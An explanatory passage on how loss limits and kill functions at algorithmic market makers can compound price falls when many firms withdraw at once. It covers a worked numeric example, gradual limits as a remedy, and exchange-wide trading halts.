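The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, so a limit that protects one firm can harm the market if other firms reach their limits at the same time. Suppose ten market makers each bid for 100 shares at every cent below the current price. A sale of 6,000 shares then lowers the price by 6 cents. If six of the market makers have limits that stop them from bidding after a 2-cent fall, the same sale lowers the price by 12 cents. If three of the remaining four also have limits, which stop them after an 8-cent fall, the sale lowers the price by 24 cents.

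Each market maker in this example has a sensible reason to stop trading, but every withdrawal makes the next one more likely. A firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, yet it can test only its own shutdown and does not know its competitors' limits. A supervisor could collect many firms' limits and look for levels at which several would stop trading at the same time.

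Past crises suggest the danger is serious. Bids disappeared during the flash crash, and in August 2007 funds acting as market makers apparently withdrew just as others had to sell. Neither case shows how much of the withdrawal was caused by automatic limits, and some firms would have stopped buying without them.

A firm can reduce the risk by making its limits gradual. For example, a market maker could halve the size of its quotes after a small loss and halve it again after a larger one, instead of cancelling all its quotes at a single threshold. It would then keep buying in a falling market for longer, so it would need enough capital to bear the extra losses.

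Exchanges can also stop trading for everyone. A market maker's kill function removes its bids while other people's sell orders keep arriving, whereas a halt also stops the selling. According to Better Regulation, the EU requires trading venues to have mechanisms for managing volatility, limits on each member's orders per second, and a kill function of their own. The five-second halt in S&P 500 futures in 2010 seems to have helped, but those futures traded in a single order book. When a share trades on several exchanges, a halt on only one can send the sellers to the others.
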